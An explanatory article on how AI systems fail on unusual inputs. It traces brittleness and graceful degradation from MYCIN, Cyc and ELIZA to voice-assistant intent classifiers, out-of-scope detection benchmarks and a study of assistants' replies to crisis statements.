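# How AI systems fail on odd inputs, from expert systems to language models

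## What brittleness and graceful degradation mean

Engineers design every AI system for a certain range of inputs, such as certain diseases for a diagnostic program, certain kinds of photograph for an image classifier, or certain requests for a chatbot. People then give it other inputs. Two old engineering terms describe much of what happens next. *Brittleness* is failure outside the situations a system's designers had in mind, usually without the system detecting that it has reached its limits. *Graceful degradation* is performance that worsens gradually as inputs get worse or parts of the system are damaged.

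The definition of brittleness goes back to a lecture about expert systems, which are programs meant to hold a human specialist's knowledge of one field. MYCIN, for instance, advised physicians on bacterial infections. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) said that these programs often performed impressively within their specialties, but that hardly any had the everyday knowledge that almost every person has, and that this lack made them "brittle". He meant that they were "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers" and that they usually did not recognize their own limitations.

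The first defect, difficulty of extension, burdens programmers, who have to write new knowledge into the program for each new kind of case. The second burdens users, because the program does not check whether a case is within its limits and so runs the same way outside its field as inside it. A program with only the first defect would be narrow but fairly safe to use, because it would reject any case it could not handle.

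*CYC*, a paper on using common-sense knowledge to overcome brittleness, extends the complaint to large software in general, which breaks on problems its builders did not foresee. The paper names the human labor of building such software as the other major limitation. The two limitations are connected because, if a program can handle only the cases someone has foreseen and written in, its coverage grows no faster than its staff can work.

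### Rules, networks and language models

A rule-based program applies instructions that people wrote one by one. In the common design that McCarthy describes, each rule has a pattern and an action. The program compares the pattern with the facts in its database. If they match, it fills in the blanks in the pattern and carries out the action; if they don't, it tries another rule. A route planner might have the rule "if a road is closed, leave it out of the route". When no pattern matches, there is no action to carry out, which gives the programmer an obvious place to put an error message. The problem is that a pattern can also match in a situation the rule's writer never imagined, and the program will still carry out the action.

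A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between many simple units (Gureckis, *Parallel Distributed Processing*), rather than in a list of rules. These strengths are numbers called weights. A unit with two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and a fixed function turns the sum into the unit's output. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs on a large set of examples are mostly right. If one weight is 0.2 and its input is off by 0.1, the sum changes by only 0.02. Connectionists (researchers who modeled the mind with such networks) claimed in 1986 that their systems degrade gracefully because they combine many small contributions, none of which is decisive.

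This arithmetic produces an output for any list of numbers of the right length, so it has no equivalent of "no rule matches". A classifier whose only possible outputs are cat and dog will give one of those labels to a photograph of a teapot. The photograph is an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one unlike the network's training data.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, each often a word or part of a word. The network then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next, given the tokens so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Odd input does not by itself stop this loop, because the probabilities always add up to one and so there is always a token to pick. "I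 don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, which the model may or may not produce.

### Two senses of graceful degradation

In everyday computing, "graceful degradation" usually refers to how a system copes with damage. TechTarget's entry on the term describes a system whose basic services keep working, usually at a reduced level, and adds that this can cost less than installing fully fault-tolerant components. Writers on AI often also apply the term when no part of the system has broken. The glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* uses it for any system that gets only slowly or marginally worse when things go wrong, and gives an unexpected input value as its example.

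ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017), an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering, has separate names for the two underlying abilities. *Fault tolerance* is the degree to which a system works as intended despite faults in its hardware or software. *Error tolerance* is the ability to continue normal operation despite erroneous inputs. A system can have either ability without the other. For example, a route planner that runs on two servers keeps working if one fails, but it may still fail on a misspelled street name.

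The confusion matters for neural networks because evidence of one ability is often mistaken for evidence of the other. The same glossary's entry for *fault tolerant* describes networks as naturally fault tolerant because they still recognize slightly varied inputs, but that ability is error tolerance. *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning* (2024) cites experiments on actual damage to ResNet18, an image-recognition network, in which accuracy fell significantly when a few critical internal values were stuck at a fixed level. Other kinds of systems can also decline gradually. *Providing Graceful Degradation*, part of an evaluation of a robot reasoning system, describes a way of representing distances and directions that accommodates both vague and precise information, so that the robot has something to work with when it has too little information.

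Poor inputs can be damaged versions of familiar ones, or they can be new. A route planner can often correct a misspelled street name, but a street that opened last week may not be on its map even if the name is spelled correctly. How well a planner handles misspellings is therefore weak evidence of how well it will handle new streets.

A third use of the term concerns overload. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* applies it to a system that keeps functioning under high load, possibly with reduced performance or accuracy, and resumes full service when the load drops. Here the individual requests may be ordinary, but there are too many of them.

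### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech treats as synonyms. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define the terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service that reaches the user departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the actual or presumed cause of the error.

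Suppose a planner's stored map shows a one-way street running in the wrong direction. This fault can lie dormant for years, until somebody requests a route through that street. The request activates the fault and produces an error, which is a wrong turn in the route the planner is assembling in memory. Nothing bad happens if the planner discards that route for a faster one, but if the wrong turn appears on the screen, the planner has failed. In this vocabulary, an odd input often activates an existing fault, so long trouble-free service on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that no such fault exists.

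Sometimes the fault is in the specification, the document that says what the system should do. For example, a route planner designed for cars might send a tall truck toward a low bridge. The planner has met its specification, but the driver is stuck. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they define failure by the system's intended function, not its written description. They concede that, under this definition, people may recognize a failure only after it happens and may disagree about whether it was one. Language models make this problem worse because nobody can write down the correct reply to every possible text.

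The taxonomy then sorts failures by how they look from outside. A *content failure* delivers wrong information, while a *timing failure* delivers information too early or too late. When both content and timing are wrong, the system either halts or becomes erratic, delivering useless output (the taxonomy's example is "babbling"). Failures are also sorted by whether the user gets a warning. In a *signaled failure*, a mechanism inside the system checks the service, detects the loss and warns the user, whereas an *unsignaled failure* comes without warning. The checking mechanism can itself fail, either by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm.

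In discussions of AI, a *silent failure* is a wrong or degraded result delivered with no sign of a problem. Avižienis and colleagues use the term for a failure in which the system delivers nothing at all. They call what AI researchers mean by a silent failure an *unsignaled failure*.

### Four outcomes for an odd input

Put together, these distinctions give four things that can happen when a system cannot handle an input properly.

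A system given an input it can't handle may stop and report an error. When someone divides a number by zero on a pocket calculator, the display shows an error until they press the clear key. They get no useful result, but they know that and have lost only a few seconds.

A system may give a reduced answer with a warning. A route planner that loses its connection to live traffic data can use typical speeds instead and add a note that its arrival times ignore current conditions. The switch to typical speeds is a *fallback*, meaning what a system does when its normal method is unavailable or has failed. In the dependability taxonomy, the planner has entered a degraded mode and signaled it. If it gave the same route without the note, the failure would be silent.

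A brittle system may give a wrong answer without warning. A driver types "Springfield", a name many American towns share, and the route planner picks one in the wrong state and gives accurate directions to it. On a simple eight-digit calculator, 1 ÷ 3 × 3 comes out as 0.9999999. The calculator's error is tiny and the planner's is hundreds of miles, but neither device shows a warning.

A program given an odd input may also never finish. Some calculators solve equations by repeated guessing, with each guess computed from the last. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, but Newton's method, a standard way to compute the guesses, has no step that detects this. Starting from 2, its guesses run 0.75, −0.29, 1.57, 0.47 and so on without settling. Someone watching the screen cannot tell a slow calculation from an endless one. The usual remedy is to limit the number of guesses, so that the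 calculator stops and reports that it found no solution.

The list of failure modes in ISO/IEC/IEEE is similar: slow operation, incorrect outputs or complete termination. It leaves out the warning, which can matter more to a user than anything else about the failure. A single request can also fail in more than one of these ways in turn, as when a route planner runs slowly for a minute and then sends the driver to the wrong Springfield.

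### Gradual decline and honest signaling

Graceful degradation describes how quickly performance falls as conditions get worse. Signaling describes whether a warning appears when, and only when, performance has fallen. Familiar devices show every combination of the two.

| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline | A phone map draws a wider circle around the user's position as the satellite signal weakens | In a tunnel, a planner estimates the car's position from its last known speed; the dot drifts off the true position and looks as sure as ever |
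| Abrupt failure | An eight-digit calculator adds correctly up to 99,999,999 and shows an error beyond it | A planner gets "Springfield, Illinois" right and, without the state's name, picks a town in Massachusetts |

Graceful degradation is only partly the opposite of brittleness as McCarthy defines it, although the glossary of *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* calls it the opposite. The planner in the tunnel declines gradually but still has the second of McCarthy's defects, because nothing on the screen shows when its estimate stops being usable. The calculator fails all at once at nine digits, but it is hard to fault for that defect.

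Tolerating a fault can even keep it from being signaled. Suppose three processors compute every result and the system goes with the majority. If one processor breaks, the other two outvote it, so the results stay correct and nobody notices. If another breaks, no reliable majority remains. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of protection masking, and they warn that it conceals a "possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy". Practical designs therefore generally add a detector that reports the first breakage even though the output is still correct.

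Which property matters more depends on how much harm a silent mistake does. Suppose two route planners are given the same 100 odd addresses. Planner A finds the right place for 90 and sends the driver somewhere wrong, without a warning, for the other 10. Planner B finds 70 and rejects 30 with a message, though it may have been able to place some of those 30 correctly. If each rejection does one unit of harm and each wrong destination does *c* units, A does 10*c* units in total and B does 30, so A is the better choice as long as a wrong destination is less than three times as bad as a rejection. That may well be true for a Sunday drive, but it is not for an ambulance, so B is safer there despite its lower accuracy.

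## Expert systems: when no rule fits, or the wrong one does

McCarthy's main example of a brittle program was MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Its builders described its workings in great detail, including the parts that went wrong. Within its field it performed about as well as specialists, so carelessness doesn't explain its failures.

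### From question to recommendation

A MYCIN consultation begins with one rule at the top of the program. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, the rule is roughly that if some organism requires therapy, the program should list the drugs likely to work and choose the best. MYCIN starts with no facts to test that condition, so it looks for other rules whose conclusions would settle it. Those rules have conditions of their own, and the program works backward through them. When it needs a fact that no rule can supply, such as the part of the body a culture came from, it asks the physician.

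MYCIN prints questions, and the physician can answer only with a word, a number or a standard phrase. The program compares each answer with a list of expected answers, then with a dictionary of synonyms, and then tries correcting the spelling. If a correction works, it prints the corrected answer and continues. If nothing matches, it prints a message that the response was not recognized, shows some sample answers and repeats the question. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session about a real patient, in which the user enters the patient's sex as "MAEL" and MYCIN prints "MALE". The user also answers "UNKNOWN" to several items, and MYCIN still recommends drugs and doses after 43 numbered questions.

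In one of Shortliffe's sample rules, gram-positive staining, a round shape and growth in chains are evidence of strength 0.7 that an organism is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (certain), with 0 for no evidence or evenly balanced evidence. Physicians can also attach a certainty factor to an answer, and if they don't, MYCIN treats the answer as certain.

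When all of a rule's conditions hold, the program fires the rule, adding its conclusion to the record of the case. The strength of the conclusion is the rule's factor multiplied by the factor of its weakest condition. If a rule has a factor of 0.8 and its three conditions have factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the program records the conclusion with a factor of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A condition's factor must exceed 0.2 for the condition to count as true. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter on the thinking behind these numbers, explains that the cut-off is practical, since pursuing weaker evidence would mean asking the physician more questions and would barely change the result.

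Often several rules support the same conclusion. If two of them contribute positive factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

The second rule closes a fraction *b* of the gap between *a* and certainty. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76.

The formula treats every rule as independent evidence, which can mislead. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.1 each combine to give 0.65, even if all ten reflect much the same observation. An early version had a worse problem because it totaled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favor to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 would leave 0.199, just under the cut-off. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports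 that this occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect inferences. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula for conflicting evidence to (*a* + *b*) / (1 − min(|*a*|, |*b*|)), which gives about 0.99 in the same case.

Small errors in the numbers mattered much less. MYCIN's performance hardly changed when the developers altered the factors on individual rules, so in that respect a program made of hand-written rules degraded gracefully.

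MYCIN could also carry on when no rule fitted. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a value that the rules fail to establish stays "UNKNOWN" unless a rule supplies a default. MYCIN ignores any rule whose conditions it cannot settle, so the consultation continues with less evidence. A physician who has typed "UNKNOWN" knows that information is missing, but would have to question the program to find out which rules it had ignored as a result.

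### An unknown bacterium and a known one

Researchers came to understand Legionnaires' disease, and the bacterium that causes it, only after Stanford had finished MYCIN. McCarthy reports that the program returns "unrecognized response" when given a new bacterium of this kind. The physician gets no advice, but can see that and will look elsewhere.

He then describes telling MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumes that the drug would kill the bacteria, but thinks the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. Later in the same lecture, in *Common Sense Knowledge*, he explains that the damaged intestine goes on losing fluid while the antibiotic is working, and that this loss is likely to be fatal.

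MYCIN could not represent this. McCarthy's list of what its variables could stand for includes bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not illness or death. The rules also did not predict the effects of a treatment. They went straight from findings to a recommendation, so a physician could not ask what would happen to the patient on penicillin, and the program could not work out that a cholera patient would lose too much fluid before the drug worked. This would have been hard to fix. McCarthy considered it a major unsolved problem of AI to find a convenient way to express what people know about events that happen at the same time.

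Symbolic programs, meaning those built from explicit rules and facts, do not always fail loudly, though people often say they do. MYCIN reported an error for the unknown bacterium but gave no warning with cholera. It checked each organism's name against a list, which caught any name that nobody had entered. The cholera bacterium was evidently on the list, and MYCIN had no similar check on whether its rules covered what mattered about the disease. If the name had been missing, the physician would have seen an error message. Adding an organism to the list without the relevant medical knowledge could therefore make MYCIN fail without warning where it would previously have reported an error.

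The certainty factors would not have revealed the problem either. A physician who typed the organism's name without qualification would have entered its identity with a certainty factor of 1, the maximum. The factor measures how well the evidence supports a conclusion within the rules, not whether the rules are adequate for the case.

McCarthy expected that, in practice, a physician would realize the diarrhea needed treatment too. The medical experts he consulted disagreed about whether MYCIN was fit for sale to doctors. Some would have accepted it if someone kept its database current, while others thought it was far from usable because it could not detect when a case exceeded its limitations. Under either view, the user has to catch errors that MYCIN does not flag, and a user who badly needs the advice may be the least able to catch them.

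### How MYCIN did on meningitis

MYCIN never went into routine use, but it did well in a careful test. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues had a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods pick ten difficult cases of infectious meningitis from hospital records. No more than three could be viral, and the set had to include tuberculous, fungal and bacterial cases. MYCIN, five faculty specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

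Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. An earlier study of blood infections was hard to interpret partly because it lacked this blinding.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
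|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (mean) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Physicians who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The best faculty member scored 62.5%, or 50 acceptable ratings out of 80 against MYCIN's 52. That gap is too small to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, though it clearly performed at the specialists' level. Like MYCIN, the treating physicians missed no treatable pathogen, but they tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs at once, while MYCIN was more selective. Whether MYCIN's rejected prescriptions were wrong was often a matter of opinion. For one case of meningitis, it chose penicillin alone, as did four of the evaluators, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN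 down.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few, but for judging brittleness, the choice of cases matters more than their number. Every patient had infectious meningitis, a disease the builders had prepared MYCIN for, so the study could not show how the program performed outside its limits. The 65% result is therefore compatible with the cholera example. Yu and colleagues suggested that MYCIN could help physicians with limited experience of a particular infection, but those physicians would also find it hardest to notice when the program made a confident recommendation outside its competence.

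### Exceptions without end

Adding a rule to replace lost fluids whenever the organism is the cholera bacterium would help with cholera, but not with other diseases whose main danger MYCIN had no terms for. The rule would also need exceptions, since some patients with heart or kidney failure cannot safely take much fluid.

AI researchers and philosophers call this the *qualification problem*. Nobody can list all the conditions that must hold for an action in the real world to have its intended effect. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. You can add more requirements until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and people will still be able to think of others.

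The 1985 paper *CYC*, by Doug Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd, gives a medical example. An expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has *x*. The rule works in many cases. Then someone traces a wrong diagnosis to the rule, which failed because *x* was something people lie about, and a programmer adds an "unless" condition. To make the condition usable, the programmer has to list the things people lie about, and will probably forget some. The list also goes out of date as people become embarrassed about different things.

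Lenat and his co-authors blame what they call a knowledge illusion. The rule looks sensible to human readers because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program lacks that knowledge, so for its purposes the rule might as well read "if F083(A, B, C) is D, conclude F002(B, C)", from which it cannot infer that a patient might lie.

Adding rules did not solve the problem, partly because a rule records what to do but not why. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that the links between findings and diagnoses in such programs condense models of disease that the rules leave out. MYCIN could recommend tetracycline for cholera without any account of how cholera kills. *Common Sense Knowledge* makes a related point using the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. People use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one they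 heard. A rule like MYCIN's captures it only as a step in one procedure, so a programmer would have to write a separate rule for each use.

Adding conditions to a rule can also prevent some wrong conclusions, but it makes the rule usable in fewer cases. Suppose a rule has twenty conditions and the physician can supply the information for each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. All twenty will be available in only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of cases. In the rest, a program like MYCIN would ignore the rule and so miss many conclusions.

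McCarthy's own proposal, in 1980, was a form of logic that lets a program assume the only obstacles to an action are the ones its facts imply. This makes the rowboat rule usable again, because nobody has to confirm that every conceivable problem is absent. But if there is an obstacle the facts don't imply, such as an unmentioned hole in the boat, the program will plan the crossing anyway and give no warning.

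### Cyc's fallback on general knowledge

The 1985 paper starts with how people cope when a problem falls outside their expertise. They turn to increasingly general knowledge, reluctantly, because it is less powerful. Some of it is the kind of fact found in an encyclopedia, and some is common sense that encyclopedia writers assume readers already have, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. People also borrow from unrelated fields by analogy, as when a doctor who is stuck thinks of an infection as an invading army and asks how to contain it. Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they had only specialist knowledge and nothing more general to fall back on.

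In 1984 he and Shepherd began Cyc, an attempt to build the missing layers by hand. They planned to encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with the unstated facts a reader needs to understand them. The article on coke, the fuel, omits the reason for making it, so the encoders had to add that industries run such processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients. A staff of 10 to 50 people would then cover about 30,000 more articles, mainly by copying and editing existing entries.

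The rule about the doctor's question shows how the fallback was meant to work. The system looks for stored ways in which a medical interview can fail and finds none. It then uses a general definition, collecting the steps of an action and negating whatever each step requires. An interview is a kind of questioning, which involves communicating and remembering. Communicating requires that the listener understands and that the speaker wants to communicate, and remembering has to be accurate. By negating these requirements, the system gets a list of exceptions that nobody had to enter specifically for interviews: the patient may have misunderstood the question, may not have wanted to tell the truth, or may have misremembered. The system can also shorten the list using general knowledge. For example, because doctors provide a service to patients, it can treat it as unlikely that the doctor did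 not want to ask the question.

Analogies were meant to suggest new rules in a similar way. A system that had matched bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons could take a military rule about using infiltrators and propose a medical counterpart. The paper acknowledges that some analogies help in one situation and are a "fatal trap" in a nearly identical one, such as the analogy between nuclear and conventional weapons. This kind of fallback can therefore be brittle too.

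The paper suggests using the fallback when someone first enters a rule and when the expert system gets stuck. MYCIN produced a recommendation for cholera without getting stuck, so only a check at the time of entry could have caught the omission, and only if the general knowledge already connected diarrhea, fluid loss and death.

Ten years later, Lenat described the results in an article also titled *CYC*. The project had taken a person-century of work, and the staff had entered about a million common-sense statements by hand, using roughly 100,000 basic concepts. They had also abandoned certainty factors in most cases, because the scheme had become unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Lenat described builders of expert systems adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. Cyc now treated each statement as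 true by default and weighed arguments for and against a conclusion.

It also attached every statement to one or more contexts. For example, the statement that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts is true in everyday life but false during heart surgery. Contexts ease the qualification problem because many rules can share one list of assumptions. But the system still has to pick the right context, and it is likely to pick the wrong one in an odd case.

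Lenat defended this manual work by arguing that computers could not learn from text until they could understand it, and could not understand it without common sense. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", a reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. In his view, someone therefore had to enter the first million facts, after which the machine could increasingly learn for itself. By 1995 he could point to working prototypes, including one that checked databases for impossible entries, such as employees hired before they were born.

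The learning never accelerated as he had predicted. Cyc eventually grew to about 30 million statements, after some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Critics call the project a failure. They say that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods from expert systems and data integration, and that it never performed on public benchmarks. The company behind it did, however, support itself for years by selling the technology. Those sales are evidence that customers found Cyc useful, but not that it could cope with situations its builders had not foreseen. The public evidence for that consists largely of examples the builders chose, which are weak support for the claim that Cyc cured brittleness.

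### Running out of time

A symbolic program can also fail to reach an answer even when it has all the knowledge it needs. For this reason, MYCIN's designers decided against starting with possible combinations of bacteria and then testing each one. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that this approach was unrealistic because there was no good way to narrow down the candidates.

If each of *n* bacteria may be present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. A program that tests a million combinations per second needs about one second for 20 bacteria, 13 days for 40, and 36,500 years for 60. Suppose that laboratory tests would normally rule out 40 of the 60. Losing those results would lengthen the search from about one second to about 36,500 years, so a limited loss of input would make the program useless.

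Working backward from a goal avoids this search but can get stuck in a loop. One of MYCIN's rules says that if the organism may be *Pseudomonas* and the patient has a certain kind of skin lesion, there is strong evidence that it is *Pseudomonas*. This makes medical sense, since an expert would ask about the lesions only if they already suspected *Pseudomonas*. But when the program tries the rule to find the organism's identity, it has to check a condition that depends on that identity, so it tries the rule again. Shortliffe solved this by holding such rules back until the program had tried all the others and marked the identity as investigated.

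Loops can also run through several rules. If A helps to establish B, B helps with C, C with D, and D with A, a search for D leads back to D. MYCIN keeps a list of everything it is currently trying to establish and ignores any rule that depends on an item on the list. In this example, it ignores the rule that uses D to establish A, and asks the physician for A if no other rule can supply it. Shortliffe notes that when several self-referring rules succeed, the order in which the program tries them can slightly affect the final certainty factor.

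A system with a richer language can reason forever without repeating itself, so a list of open goals is not enough to stop it. For example, if a program has the rule that every person has a mother who is also a person, it can start from one patient and infer a mother, a grandmother and so on forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a conclusion follows in general logic of this kind. Cyc used such a logic, with extensions. Its builders gave up completeness, the guarantee of finding every conclusion that follows from the facts, in return for speed and a more expressive language.

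They also let a request specify how much computation to spend before giving up. The 1985 paper warns that a request for a single value could otherwise start a cascade of processing that lasted minutes or longer. A limit guarantees that the program stops, but it doesn't determine how the program reports the result. "I found no drug interaction in the time allowed" is a signaled failure. If the program shortens this to "no interaction", it makes a medical claim that the unfinished search doesn't support.

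## Early assistants: matched phrases and stock replies

MYCIN could print "unrecognized response" because it compared each answer with a list of expected ones. A program that converses in ordinary sentences has no complete list to check against, so its designer has to decide how it should handle sentences it can't interpret. ELIZA, an early conversational program, was designed to keep the conversation going.

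### ELIZA's keywords and templates

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that ran on a shared computer at MIT. The user typed a sentence and the program typed a reply. Its rules were in a separate file called a script, and the only serious scripts at the time imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions.

The program scanned each sentence for ranked keywords and based its reply on the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", for example, both "I" and "everybody" could be keywords. Weizenbaum recommended ranking "everybody" higher because people who use the word usually have somebody specific in mind. The program could then ask "Who in particular are you thinking of".

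Each keyword came with sentence templates. One template matched sentences of the form "I am ..." and had a list of replies, such as "How long have you been ...". The program copied the rest of the user's sentence into a reply, and it used the replies in turn to avoid repetition.

The program could copy any words into its reply. Under the published script, the first reply to "I am having a heart attack" would be "Is it because you are having a heart attack that you came to me". MYCIN's advice on cholera went wrong in much the same way, because a rule matched a situation its author had not had in mind.

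The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords, so users often typed sentences that contained none of them. For those sentences, the script supplied four remarks. The first was "I am not sure I understand you fully", and the others urged the user to continue, asked what the statement brought to mind, or asked how strongly they felt about the subject. The program used them in order, whatever the user had typed. It had not understood the sentence at all, but from a therapist the first remark sounds like an invitation to say more.

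ELIZA had a second way to handle a sentence without keywords. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword, the program stored a reworded copy of the sentence for later. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user mentions early on that their boyfriend made them come here, and much later types the single word "Bullies." The script had no rule for that word, so the program retrieved the stored sentence and asked whether this had anything to do with the boyfriend. It would have given the same reply to any other word it had no rule for, although the reply reads like a therapist's insight.

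Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because one party can appear to know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. Users likewise read understanding into the program's replies until the replies become too hard to explain away.

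Joseph Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers. He also wrote that one of the program's main objectives had been to conceal its lack of understanding. A useful system, he wrote, would instead have to reveal what it had misunderstood so that the user could supply what was missing.

### From speech to action

The voice assistants of the 2010s, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, had to carry out requests like setting an alarm. A vague reply was no use for this, so they needed a more definite interpretation of what the user had said.

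*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Alexa handled requests to its "skills", add-on programs written by outside developers. Speech recognition software first turned the sound into text. An *intent classifier* then matched the text to one of a fixed set of actions, and *slot filling* extracted the details the action needed. For "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking", the intent is a transfer, and the slots are the amount and the two accounts. Alexa sent the intent and slots to the developer's program, which carried out the request and returned a reply for Alexa to speak.

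Developers listed each skill's intents and wrote some sample phrases for each intent, from which the system learned to recognize other wordings. They could not provide many samples because the skill was new and they had no record of what users would say to it. The design also made Alexa's built-in functions unavailable while a skill was open, so an ordinary request that had worked a minute earlier could fail.

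### Choosing a threshold

An intent classifier gives each intent a score, often a probability. Google Cloud's *Intent matching* sets out the usual decision rule, as used in Dialogflow, a Google product for building assistants. If *p* is the highest score and *t* is a threshold that the developer sets, then

- if *p* ≥ *t*, the system acts on the intent with that score;
- if *p* < *t*, it uses a fallback.

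The standard fallback, according to Google Cloud's *Default intents*, is a stock reply such as "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?"

A high score may mean only that one supported intent fits much better than the others. Suppose an assistant can send texts and edit to-do lists but can't create contacts. A user says "create a contact labeled mom", and the classifier gives the texting intent 0.80, perhaps because many of its sample texts were to mothers. Another user says "nuke all items on my todo list", and the correct intent gets only 0.75 because the wording is unusual. No threshold handles both requests correctly. At 0.70 the assistant acts on both, at 0.78 it acts on the contact request and refuses the to-do request, and at 0.85 it refuses both.

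Over many requests, changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The table shows invented but plausible results for 1,000 requests, 900 of which the assistant supports. For simplicity, we assume that the assistant never confuses two supported intents. Each refusal of a supported request counts as one unit of harm.

| Threshold | Supported requests refused | Unsupported requests acted on | Total harm if a wrong action is as bad as a refusal | Total harm if a wrong action is 10 times as bad |
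|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 60 | 78 | 618 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 35 | 98 | 413 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 10 | 190 | 280 |

The lowest threshold is best for an assistant that plays music, where a wrong action means a few seconds of the wrong song, and the highest is best for one that moves money. An assistant that does both should use a different threshold for each.

Engineers can also start with the mistake they most want to limit. In *Joint Learning of Domain Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection with Dynamic Class Weighting*, Kim and Kim (2018) trained a classifier for Amazon Alexa to be as accurate as possible while keeping the share of unsupported requests it accepted at a chosen level.

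### Requests outside the list

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) tested how well real classifiers recognized requests they did not support. Its dataset contains 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 that fit none of them. Paid online workers wrote the requests in the style people use with assistants. Most earlier datasets contained no unsupported requests, and the few studies that tested them used ones that differed substantially from the supported requests. In the new dataset, the unsupported requests resembled the supported ones in style and often in topic, which makes the test harder but closer to actual use.

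The most accurate classifier was BERT, a neural network already trained on a large amount of text, which the researchers trained further on their requests. With a threshold, it chose the right intent for 96.2% of supported requests but recognized only 52.3% of the 1,000 unsupported ones. An assistant using it would have matched the other 477 to some intent and acted on them. Dialogflow recognized 26.7% of the unsupported requests with the same method.

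Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best score over all the intents, counting "out of scope" as just one more intent. With a stricter threshold, BERT would probably have caught more than 52.3% of the unsupported requests, but it would also have refused more of the supported ones, which these systems handled well.

They also tried training the classifiers on examples of unsupported requests. BERT recognized 40.3% of the unsupported requests in the test after training on 100 examples, and 59.2% after training on 250. The best result was 66%, from a toolkit called Rasa. More examples would presumably help further, but they are hard to collect. Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote as unsupported examples were actually unsupported, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. Nobody can list everything a user might ask for, and developers of expert systems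 had a similar problem with exceptions.

### Statements about suicide, violence and illness

Failing to recognize what a user means can matter a great deal when the user is in danger. For *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence*, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) spoke nine fixed phrases to a total of 68 phones running Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice or Microsoft's Cortana. They repeated each phrase until they got no new replies.

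Siri and Google Now responded to "I want to commit suicide" with the number of a suicide prevention helpline. S Voice gave a sympathetic reply but no number, and Cortana ran a web search. Only Cortana gave a helpline in response to "I was raped", while a typical reply from Siri was "I don't know what you mean by 'I was raped'". None of the four recognized "I am being abused" or "I was beaten up by my husband".

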